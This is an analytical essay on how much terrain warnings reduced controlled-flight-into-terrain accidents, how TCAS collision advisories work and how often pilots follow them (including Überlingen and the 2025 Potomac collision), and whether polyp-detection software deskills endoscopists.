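According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the crew told the controller that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The military stopped jamming at the controllers' request, and the crew then reported seeing Ruidoso, their destination, about 31 miles away. The controller cleared them for a visual approach on a moonless night, although mountains rising to 10,201 feet lay between them and the airport. Controllers told the military that it could resume jamming. The aircraft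 began to descend at about the time the jamming restarted, and it hit the ground at about 9,950 feet.

The NTSB did not say whether the aircraft had terrain warning equipment or whether any alert sounded. US rules would have required at least Class B equipment if the aircraft had six or more passenger seats, but the NTSB did not say how many it had. In the last 41 seconds of recorded data, the aircraft climbed about 420 feet, or roughly 600 feet per minute. That looks too gentle for an escape manoeuvre at full power, though the crew may have been reacting to something they saw or heard. If the aircraft had a terrain awareness system, the jamming could have disabled its forward-looking alerts as the crew descended towards the ridge. The preliminary findings neither support nor rule this out.

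## How much of the fall in accidents the warnings explain

The aircraft that crashed in New Mexico was a small turboprop; in large airliners, crashes of this kind have become very rare. CFIT killed more than 9,000 people between the start of airline jet service and the mid-1990s, according to the FAA and Flight Safety Foundation's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Education and Training Aid*. For 2025, IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists one CFIT accident in 38.7 million commercial flights. Terrain warnings spread between those dates, but so did radar, landing aids, navigation computers and better crew training, so the accident counts alone don't show how much the warnings contributed.

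### The fall after 1974

CFIT accidents peaked in 1973. According to the training aid, the United States had eight a year before airlines installed GPWS. For the period afterward, the training aid gives two different rates, one accident every two years and one every five, and does not explain the difference. These rates imply falls of 94 percent and 97.5 percent.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) noted signs of a fall in such accidents in the United States, but none yet worldwide. It suggested that this was because some countries did not follow ICAO's standard and recommendations on GPWS.

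The timing fits GPWS well, but some of the US fall probably had other causes. Accidents would probably have fallen somewhat after a record year anyway. The first GPWS model was also unreliable, because manufacturers had rushed to meet the 1975 deadline. In a survey soon afterwards, 83 percent of pilots had concerns about false or nuisance alerts. A device that so many pilots doubted is unlikely to have prevented nearly all the accidents by itself.

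US regional airlines offer a better comparison, because for years they flew in the same country without having to install GPWS. They lost an average of three aircraft a year to CFIT, while the large airlines lost about one every two years. In 1992 the FAA extended the requirement to all turbine-powered commuter and charter aeroplanes with ten or more passenger seats. AlliedSignal, which made the equipment, told the FAA that the CFIT risk in turboprops then fell by a factor of 20 to 30.

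Accidents therefore fell at different times in the two groups of airlines, in each case after GPWS arrived, whereas better radar would have helped both groups at about the same time. The comparison is imperfect because regional airlines probably flew more often to small airports with few landing aids, and because the second fall is the manufacturer's own estimate. It is still some of the best evidence that GPWS itself made a difference.

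### The British study of 17 crashes

The UK Civil Aviation Authority also looked at individual crashes, starting with 350 fatal accidents to aircraft above 5,700 kilograms between January 1976 and February 1982. Among the passenger accidents it could classify, controlled flight into the ground killed the most people, more than 2,000 in 48 accidents. The authority then selected 17 crashes into high ground, all involving jets or turboprops that should have had GPWS under ICAO's standard or recommendations.

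Eleven of the 17 aircraft had no working GPWS. Nine had never had it, and the airline had disabled it in the other two so that they would match others in the fleet. The authority judged that GPWS would probably have warned nine of the 11 crews early enough to avoid the accident. In the tenth case, the authority lacked the terrain data to be sure. In the eleventh, the crew had set the aircraft up for landing, which switches off Mode 4.

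Four aircraft had working equipment, and the authority could not establish the status of the remaining two. The records of the four equipped aircraft show how a warning could fail:

- One crew responded promptly and correctly, but the warning came only six seconds before impact. The authority noted that a newer model would have sounded earlier.
- One crew had 27 seconds. They added power but made a level turn instead of climbing. The warning stopped as they crossed a valley, and they hit the ground soon afterwards.
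- One crew had 13 seconds. They stopped their descent and flew level until a wing clipped the top of a mountain.
- The fourth accident left too little information about the warnings.

The second and third crews did respond to the warning, but they seem to have thought a moderate change would correct their path. The escape manoeuvre requires a maximum climb to prevent this mistake.

Of the 15 aircraft whose status the authority knew, 11 were unequipped and four, or 27 percent, had working GPWS. Whether this shows that GPWS reduced accidents depends on what share of comparable flights had it. If 27 percent did, the device made no difference to the accident rate. If half did, the rate with GPWS was about 64 percent lower. US airlines, which all had to have GPWS, probably flew well over 27 percent of the world's airline flights, so the study points to a benefit. With only four accidents in the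 equipped group, the size of that benefit is very uncertain.

The same caution applies to a later Dutch study. It covered 156 CFIT accidents in commercial operations from 1988 to 1994, and 75 percent of the aircraft did not have GPWS (Young, 2025, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). Aircraft without it were probably also smaller and older on average, and more often flew for airlines with less money for training.

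### Cali and the preventability studies

On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, hit a ridge northeast of Cali, Colombia, on approach, killing 159 people. Its first-generation GPWS sounded too late for the crew to clear the mountain. The NTSB recommended that the FAA examine the new enhanced system and, if it was effective, require it on all transport aircraft.

The FAA commissioned two studies from the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, on whether a warning system would have prevented accidents that happened from 1985 to 1995. One study covered airline and commuter flights. The other covered 44 accidents to private turbine-powered aircraft, and the centre concluded that GPWS could have prevented 33 of them (75 percent) and the enhanced system 42 (95 percent).

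Potter's summary of both studies for the FAA gave the share of preventable accidents as 95 to 100 percent. The upper figure evidently comes from the airline and commuter study, which covered only nine accidents. Even if the enhanced system could have prevented all nine, the true share might be as low as about 72 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

NBAA and AOPA, which opposed the rule, had other objections. NBAA reviewed the private accidents and thought that only six could have been related to CFIT, blaming most of them on errors such as descending below the minimum altitude. This objection is weak because, as the FAA replied, a crew that flies a working aircraft into a hill has always made some earlier mistake, and the warning is meant to let them correct it. AOPA made the better point that nobody knew whether those crews would have responded quickly and correctly.

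Mortimer and von Thaden (2000), in *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, found 15 CFIT crashes by US commuter and charter operators between 1983 and 1998 and gave brief accounts of them to 26 experienced pilots. For each crash, the pilots estimated the probability that the crew would have avoided it with the enhanced system. The median was 59 percent.

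The two results are compatible if Volpe's figure mainly reflects whether a useful warning would have sounded, while the pilots' figure also includes how the crew would have responded. In that case, dividing 59 by 95 suggests that the pilots expected about six in ten warned crews to save themselves. This estimate is rough because the two groups of accidents were different.

Hindsight probably makes both estimates too high. People who judge a crash afterward know that the mountain was there, so a warning seems more compelling to them than it might have to a crew who believed they were somewhere else. But studies of crashes also select crews who were having an unusually bad day, and an average crew might have made better use of the warning. The estimates may also understate the benefit of the terrain display, which can keep a crew from getting close enough to trigger an alert.

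### Sixty million flights without an accident

Once airlines were using the enhanced system, researchers could study its actual record instead of estimating what warnings it would have given. In May 2006, Potter reported that no US-registered aircraft with TAWS had had a CFIT accident, whether in airline, charter or private service. The FAA's accident investigators unofficially knew of no such accident anywhere in the world. The 2013 crash at Birmingham was a later exception.

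By then, the requirement had applied to the whole US turbine fleet for only 14 months. The nine airline and commuter accidents that Volpe analysed had happened at a rate of less than one a year, so even with no improvement, the chance of none in 14 months was about 40 percent. The private fleet gives stronger evidence. At the rate of the 44 private accidents that Volpe analysed, it would have been expected to have between four and five in that time, and the chance of none would have been about 1 percent.

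In an article written before the US deadline of March 2005, AIN cited Honeywell figures showing that aircraft with the enhanced system had made more than 60 million flights in seven years without a CFIT accident. Honeywell's engineers estimated the risk at about one accident per million flights without any warning system and one per three million with GPWS. They had expected one per 30 million with the enhanced system.

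A record of zero accidents does not mean zero risk, but it does limit how large the risk can plausibly be. Suppose that each flight has the same small probability *r* of a CFIT accident, independent of the others. The chance of no accidents in *N* flights is then very close to e^(−*rN*). The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance is only 5 percent. That happens when *rN* is about 3, so with 60 million flights:

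*r* = 3 / 60 million = 0.05 per million flights, or one accident per 20 million

This bound is 20 times lower than the rate Honeywell gave for aircraft without warnings, and nearly seven times lower than the rate with GPWS. The same formula gives the chance of a clean record at other rates:

| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 60 million flights | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million (no warning system) | 60 | Effectively zero |
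| 1 per 3 million (GPWS) | 20 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 per 10 million | 6 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 per 20 million (upper bound) | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 per 30 million (Honeywell's prediction) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

Luck cannot explain the difference from the GPWS rate. But even if Honeywell's prediction was exactly right, there was a one in seven chance of seeing no accidents, so AIN had too little evidence to write that the system was performing better than advertised.

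Airlines that bought the system before they had to were probably richer and more careful than average, and many of their aircraft were new, so they might have had few accidents with the old equipment too. But this would explain the whole record only if their accident rate was already around one per 20 million flights or lower. Such a rate is possible for the best airlines but far below the average, so the enhanced system probably explains a good part of the record.

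The count also depends on what qualifies as an accident. The aircraft that hit power lines in 2006 had the enhanced system, but AeroSafety World (2008) lists the collision as a "serious incident". One missed or reclassified accident in the 60 million flights would raise the upper bound from 0.05 to 0.08 per million.

### The manufacturer's figures

Honeywell supplied the number of flights, the earlier accident rates and the prediction. It had better data than anyone else, but it also sold the product, and its published figures are hard to reconcile:

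| Where the figure appeared | Group | CFIT risk |
|---|---|---|
| AIN | Aircraft with GPWS | 1 in 3 million flights |
| AIN | Aircraft with the enhanced system, predicted | 1 in 30 million |
| FlightGlobal | North American and western European airlines | 1 in 93 million |
| FlightGlobal | Much of the rest of the world | 1 in 16 million |
| Honeywell, 2014 | Aircraft with the enhanced system | Less than 1 in 20 million |

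Bateman gave the regional figures to FlightGlobal. He said the risk had fallen by a factor of 100 in North America and western Europe but was "stagnant" in much of the rest of the world, where fewer airlines had added the equipment to older aircraft. If both statements were literally true, the rest of the world would once have been about 17 times safer than North America and western Europe, which is not believable. The two figures probably cover different periods or kinds of aircraft.

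Honeywell's *Backgrounder* (2014) makes the more modest claim in the last row. Bateman was also more restrained in HindSight, where he called the system "not a panacea". The direction of all these estimates is believable because it agrees with the FAA's record and the accident investigations, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

### Recent figures and the 98 percent claim

The best recent data on large jets come from another manufacturer, Airbus. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (February 2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, but not business jets or turboprops. It divides the jets into four generations. The second, from 1964, had better autopilots than the first. The third, from 1980, added electronic displays and flight management systems, and the fourth, from 1988, added electronic flight controls. The rate of fatal CFIT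 accidents is 87 percent lower for the third generation than for the second. The fourth generation has had no fatal CFIT accidents in the last ten years.

Airbus also calculates, using ten-year moving averages, that the fatal CFIT rate for all these jets fell by 94 percent over the last 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights by aircraft with both a flight management system and TAWS rose from 68 to 99 percent.

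In March 2026, NBAA gave a higher figure, stating that TAWS had "driven a 98% reduction" in airline CFIT over the past two decades. The number circulates widely, but NBAA cites no source for it and its origin is unclear. Airbus's figure for a similar period is 94 percent, which leaves three times as much of the original risk (6 percent rather than 2). The US fall from eight accidents a year to one every five years is 97.5 percent, which rounds to 98, but it happened after 1974, before TAWS existed. Airbus's figure is the better one to use until someone produces the data behind NBAA's. It does not show that TAWS drove the reduction either, because Airbus credits several technologies together.

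IATA uses a broader count, which includes turboprops and aircraft built anywhere, as long as they weigh at least 5,700 kilograms and fly commercially. The only CFIT accident it recorded in 2025 involved an Antonov An-24 turboprop of Angara Airlines, which hit the ground about 15 kilometres short of the runway on July 24. According to IATA, 48 people died, about one in eight of all those killed on board commercial aircraft that year. Airbus's statistics do not include the accident because the An-24 is a Soviet-built turboprop.

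IATA may also be missing some cases, because it puts accidents in a category called "other end state" when it has too little information to classify them. Of the accidents between 2019 and 2023, 37 percent still had no published final report.

CFIT is still fairly common outside the airlines. Using data from the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database, NBAA counted 38 such accidents to jets and turboprops from 2017 to 2025, which killed 114 people. Thirty-three happened en route or on approach. NBAA does not give the number of flights or say how many of the aircraft had TAWS, so the count does not show whether the equipment failed, the crews ignored it or the aircraft never had it.

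### What else changed

The spread of equipment does not seem to explain the whole 94 percent fall, judging by Airbus's numbers. If aircraft with a flight management system and TAWS have 87 percent less CFIT risk than the others, as in the comparison between generations, raising their share of flights from 68 to 99 percent would cut the overall rate by only about 66 percent.

Some of the difference may be due to terrain warnings. The third generation entered service 16 years before the enhanced system, so its average includes many flights with only GPWS. The 87 percent figure therefore probably understates what current equipment can do. Newer software and satellite positioning also improved the warnings on aircraft that already had them. The rest of the difference must come from changes outside the warning system.

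Navigation equipment is the hardest of these to separate from TAWS. Flight management systems and navigation displays could have helped crews like that of TWA Flight 514 before any warning sounded, and they often came in the same new aircraft as the terrain system. They were not enough to prevent the crash at Cali, which involved a Boeing 757, a model Airbus classes among the third-generation jets that have them. But one crash cannot show how many others they prevented.

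Controllers contributed to the danger too. In *An investigation of reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain*, a study for NASA, Porter and Loomis (1981) reviewed 258 reports of flights that came into danger from terrain without the crew realising. Human error was a factor in 64 percent of the incidents that posed an actual threat, and about two-thirds of the errors were the controllers'. The most common controller error was directing an aircraft below the minimum altitude for radar guidance. Better radar and automatic low-altitude warnings in the control room could therefore remove much of the danger. The FAA introduced both in the same period as GPWS.

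Airports also installed more instrument landing systems, and lights that show pilots whether they are on the correct descent path. These helped during descent and approach, when about 70 percent of the accidents in the Dutch study happened.

Crew training improved later. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation set up an international task force that aimed to halve CFIT accidents in five years. The task force had more than 150 representatives from airlines, manufacturers and other organisations, and it produced checklists and the training aid. Young believes the effort paid off, though he was writing for the foundation that led it. Training probably also makes the warnings more valuable, because a crew that has practised the escape manoeuvre is less likely to level off or turn. Part of the benefit therefore comes from combining training with warnings, and any division of that part between them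 would be arbitrary.

Honeywell's figures support a mixed explanation for the 1970s as well. The company estimates that GPWS cut the risk to about a third, but US accidents fell to a sixteenth or less. Even if GPWS reduced the risk by as much as Honeywell estimates, other changes must have cut the remaining accidents by a factor of five or more. The estimate is rough and not specific to the United States, but Honeywell has more reason than any other company to credit GPWS.

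Terrain warnings were probably the largest single cause of the fall in airline CFIT. Two groups of US airlines got the warnings at different times, and accidents fell in each group afterwards. The early record of the enhanced system was also too good to be luck. But the data don't support a precise share, or claims that the warnings explain nearly all of the fall. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, the foundation's president, Hassan Shahidi, reasonably called TAWS ["one of the key contributors"] to the decline in fatal accidents.

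### Light aircraft and autopilots

Accidents also fell among light aircraft, though US rules have never required most of them to have terrain warnings. Another Volpe study, cited by a manufacturers' association in comments on the FAA's 2000 rule, counted 121 CFIT accidents in US general aviation (which covers most private flying) in 1991 and 68 in 1994. The enhanced system did not exist yet, so something else must explain that fall, though three years is a short period and the number of flights may also have changed.

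About 40 of these accidents now happen each year, roughly half of them fatal, according to the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group of government and industry experts. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports on a briefing that the committee published on November 16, 2026. The committee says better technology for showing pilots their surroundings has helped reduce these accidents, but warns that reliance on autopilots, and the resulting loss of manual flying skill, contributes to them.

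The FAA page *CFIT/Automation Overreliance*, last updated in February 2022, had already called reliance on automation a precursor to CFIT. Neither the page nor Walsh's article gives the number of accidents in which an autopilot played a part. Without that number and the share of ordinary flights that use an autopilot, we cannot tell whether autopilots raise the risk overall. Autopilots also reduce a pilot's workload, which may prevent other accidents.

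Other causes are better documented. In 11 of the 41 CFIT accidents the committee studied, the pilot had continued flying by sight into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, although six of the pilots had qualified to fly on instruments. More than three-quarters of CFIT accidents in general aviation happen in daylight, and over half of those in good visibility. Many involve wires, which are hard to see.

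The committee's concern about autopilots is close to Bainbridge's. Its example is ice building up unnoticed while the autopilot holds the aircraft's altitude. Some light-aircraft autopilots cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, so they hold the selected heading and altitude even when a hill is in the way.

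## Other advisory systems: aircraft collision warnings and medical image reading

Terrain warnings gave pilots a better chance of avoiding a crash and left them in command of the aircraft. That success may have depended on conditions that other advisory systems do not share. Terrain does not move, and most pilots never hear a genuine warning about it. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns of other aircraft, whose pilots are also deciding what to do. Software that reads medical images advises doctors all day, on a task central to their job.

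### Time to closest approach

A collision between an airliner and a private aircraft over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to have it in US airspace by the end of 1993. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It works independently of air traffic control, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

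As the FAA explains in its booklet on the system, TCAS decides when to alert mainly by time, not distance. It estimates the time to closest approach, called tau, by dividing the distance between the two aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

tau = range / closing speed

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the crew hear "Traffic, traffic" when tau falls to 48 seconds, and start looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", which tells them how to avoid it. TCAS gives these alerts only if the other aircraft is also at a similar altitude or soon will be.

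Two airliners flying straight at each other at 36,000 feet, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The first alert sounds 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory sounds at 35 seconds, when they are 8.75 nautical miles apart.

The formula works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, tau would not fall to 35 seconds until the aircraft were about 360 metres apart. TCAS therefore also treats any aircraft within a fixed distance, 1.1 nautical miles at this altitude, as close enough for an advisory. The time thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes to limit unnecessary alerts. Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground, TCAS issues the resolution advisory at 15 seconds.

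### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate which aircraft will climb. The first unit to detect a threat projects the other aircraft's path and calculates how much vertical separation its own aircraft would gain by climbing or by descending. It picks the direction that gives more separation, unless that would mean crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction gives enough. It then sends a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction, and repeats the message every second. Occasionally both units pick the same direction at the same moment. Each unit has a unique address, and the one with the higher address then reverses its choice.

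TCAS assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds, change the flight path with a force of a quarter of a g, and settle at 1,500 feet per minute. In the example above, reaching that rate takes about three seconds, which leaves 27 seconds at 25 feet per second. By the closest approach, the aircraft has moved about 710 feet up or down. The system aims for at least 600 feet at that altitude, so one crew can prevent the collision alone, provided that the other crew does not fly the same way:

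| What the second crew does while the first follows its advisory | Vertical separation at closest approach (feet) |
|---|---|
| Follows its own advisory | 1,420 |
| Stays level | 710 |
| Climbs or descends with the first aircraft, at the same rate | 0 |

A crew that flies opposite to a collision warning's instruction can do more harm than a crew that does nothing. Terrain warnings do not have this problem because terrain does not move.

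### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich working two stations alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the 757's crew received one to descend.

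The 757's pilots followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who could not see the advisories and repeated his instruction to descend. The two aircraft each descended about 1,100 feet and collided less than a minute after his first call, killing all 71 people on board.

Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller had not told the 757 to change altitude, so under the controller's plan it would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans. Blaming the Tupolev's pilots alone would be unfair, since German investigators found that the international, national and airline rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

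The accident also exposed a weakness in the TCAS software. The version in use could reverse its instructions, but did so poorly when two aircraft at nearly the same altitude were both climbing or both descending. The next version, 7.1, can detect that one crew is flying against its advisory and reverse the instructions to both. According to the FAA, the change was also a response to a near collision in Japan in 2001, in which pilots had likewise flown opposite to their advisory.

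### The machine's advice comes first

The rule now explicitly requires a crew to follow a resolution advisory that conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to fly in the opposite direction. The FAA allows them not to comply if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. A crew that does not respond takes over responsibility for separation.

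Controllers give up more authority than pilots do. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others. The controller resumes responsibility when, for example, the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude. Most controllers cannot see the advisories on their displays, so they learn of one only when the pilots report it by radio. If the pilots report it late, the controller may unknowingly contradict the advisory, as happened at Überlingen.

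Putting TCAS first in those seconds makes sense because the two units exchange messages every second, whereas European controllers' radar systems typically update every four seconds. A spoken instruction also takes time, and another transmission can block it. But TCAS does not account for terrain, so terrain warnings still take priority over it.

The FAA maintains that TCAS does not diminish the pilot's authority, which is formally true because nothing stops a pilot from flying against its advisory. In practice, the rule leaves a crew with even less discretion than a terrain warning does, because the other crew is relying on them. By giving up some choice, both crews gain effective control, since each can count on the other to move in the opposite direction, which neither could arrange alone in 35 seconds.

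### How well it works and how often pilots comply

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent, even after counting the few that TCAS itself causes. The figure comes from modelling, not from a comparison of accident counts before and after TCAS was introduced. It also depends on pilots responding in the way the software was designed for, and many do not.

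The best evidence on compliance comes from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial resolution advisories, or about one per 7,000 hours. A pilot who spent a 15,000-hour career in that airspace could expect about two. Michalski and Drozdowski excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, because crews had too little time to respond, and analysed the remaining 1,176.

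The researchers judged compliance in two ways. The strict method asked whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate. The more lenient one allowed five seconds for the pilot to react, and then a normal acceleration:

| Method | Followed after 8 seconds (percent) | Followed after 12 seconds (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38 | 55 |
| Lenient | 55 | 54 |

The strict figure at eight seconds understates compliance, since a pilot in level flight who responds exactly as TCAS is designed for will only just be reaching the required rate by then. The lenient method is fairer, and by that method another 31 percent of crews were responding in the right direction at eight seconds, but too weakly. Compliance was lowest for advisories to climb or descend, at no more than about a third by either method.

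Pilots are often said to ignore advisories because they can see the other aircraft. The FAA attributes most cases of no response to this or to parallel approaches in clear weather. The first explanation doesn't fit the European data well. Pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time at high altitude, where closing speeds are greater, yet above 29,000 feet they followed only four of 28 climb advisories, as measured by the strict method. The radar data cannot show what the crews saw or thought, so their reasons remain unclear.

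Unwanted advisories may be part of the explanation. About 65 percent of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying at the next level. The software projects the aircraft's current path without accounting for the crew's plan to level off.

TCAS probably reduces risk noticeably less than the modelled figure. If correct responses cut the risk to 10 percent and all the others achieved nothing, 55 percent compliance would leave about half of the original risk. The true figure is lower, because weak responses still add some separation and the other crew may respond properly. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that in a 14-day sample about 2 percent of airline flights had either no working TCAS or a setting that suppresses resolution advisories. They believed that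 crews had usually chosen that setting by mistake.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

The standard response to a resolution advisory is to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. On some Airbus airliners, pilots can instead leave the autopilot on to fly it for them. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, the first traffic alert arms this function and the resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed just inside the recommended range. Pilots can take over at any time, so they keep more control than they would with a system that acts unprompted.

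Crews left the autopilot on in 91 percent of the advisories on more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. Airbus does not give the number of advisories, but at the European rate it was probably no more than a couple of hundred. The 91 percent figure is good evidence that pilots accept the function. It does not show how much compliance improved, though an autopilot is unlikely to respond late or in the wrong direction. When Airbus published the article, the function was active on just over 30 percent of its A320-family and A330 aircraft, although many others already had the necessary equipment.

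*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which pilots complied fully with advisories in 68 percent of runs. An automatic response raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, perhaps because pilots were reluctant to let a machine do something that looks so dangerous. Training also improved compliance while leaving the flying to the pilot.

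### Washington, January 2025

TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, because an instruction to descend could send an aircraft into the ground and because aircraft near a runway are often legitimately close together. The terrain clearance floors end short of the runway because of a similar compromise.

On January 29, 2025, at 8:48 pm, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River. The jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, about half a mile away. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision partly to failures by the FAA and the Army in designing the airspace and managing its risks.

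The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no resolution advisory because of the altitude limit, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The crew heard only "Traffic, traffic", and pilots may not leave their assigned path on that alert alone. Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that the crew had about one second to react before the impact. Like the crew of TWA Flight 514, they had full authority over a working aircraft but no time to avoid the crash.

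The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts. Its crew were wearing night vision goggles and believed they could see the jet. A blocked transmission also kept them from hearing part of the controller's instruction to pass behind it. Their mistake shows a danger in letting crews disregard an advisory when they have the other aircraft in sight. Pilots can be looking at the wrong aircraft and still be sure it is the right one, much as CFIT crews can be sure of a position that is wrong.

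Newer systems might have helped. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which the helicopter carried ACAS Xr, a successor to TCAS for rotorcraft that is still under development. ACAS Xr reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half, even with the altitude limits on the airliner's TCAS unchanged. Niles writes that ACAS Xr would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react, though he may have confused it with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. Eight seconds is only one more than the crew of Flight 514 had.

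### Software that looks for polyps

A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for and removes polyps, especially adenomas, which can develop into cancer. As the doctor withdraws the camera, detection software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether each marked area is a polyp and what to do about it. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

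Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time computer-aided detection of colorectal neoplasia during colonoscopy*, combined 21 randomised trials and found an adenoma detection rate of 44 percent with the software and 36 percent without it. The extra adenomas are mostly very small, and nobody has yet shown that finding them prevents deaths from cancer. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that examinations with the software took only nine seconds longer, but doctors removed 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless.

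Results outside trials have been weaker. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that both a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies and a large trial in everyday practice found no effect on experienced endoscopists' detection rate.

In breast cancer screening, the best-known evidence is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 80,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and one radiologist read those with low scores while two read those with high scores. In the first results, published in 2023, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Radiologists in the software group also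 did 44 percent fewer readings. The software does slightly more than advise, since it determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. Fewer readings also mean less practice, but the trial did not measure how well radiologists read without the software afterwards.

### Polish endoscopists without the software

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for that kind of loss at four Polish centres that had introduced detection software but still performed some colonoscopies without it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

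The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the later rate as 22.1 percent. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

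One possible explanation is that the software changes how doctors search. In an earlier experiment that Pedersen and colleagues cite, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box may scan less thoroughly when it is off. Such a change of habit might reverse faster than a loss of skill.

The main criticism is that the study was retrospective and did not assign patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and a change in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The change in the mix of patients is perhaps the most serious of these. Once a clinic has the software, the patients examined without it may, for example, have a lower risk of adenomas than those examined before. The association remained after the researchers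 adjusted for several differences, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded.

### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and finally after its removal. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate:

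| Endoscopists | Before the software (percent) | With the software (percent) | After its removal (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss in either group after it was removed. Individually, six doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

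This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish finding. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using the software in some examinations when researchers measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if the effect is real but temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Ordinary learning over the two years could also have hidden a loss among the seven inexperienced doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

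Trainees may even benefit from learning with the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists in Poland who had learned with and without it, and found that those who had learned with it later had better results. The study covered only six doctors, so differences in their ability could easily explain the result.

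### Rare warnings and constant advice

All of these systems leave the final decision to a person, though the mammography software also decides how many people examine the images. The polyp software may erode endoscopists' skill because it advises them in every examination, on the search they have trained for years to do. Terrain warnings and resolution advisories had little chance to erode pilots' skill, since they interrupt a pilot perhaps a few times in a career. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would predict this difference.

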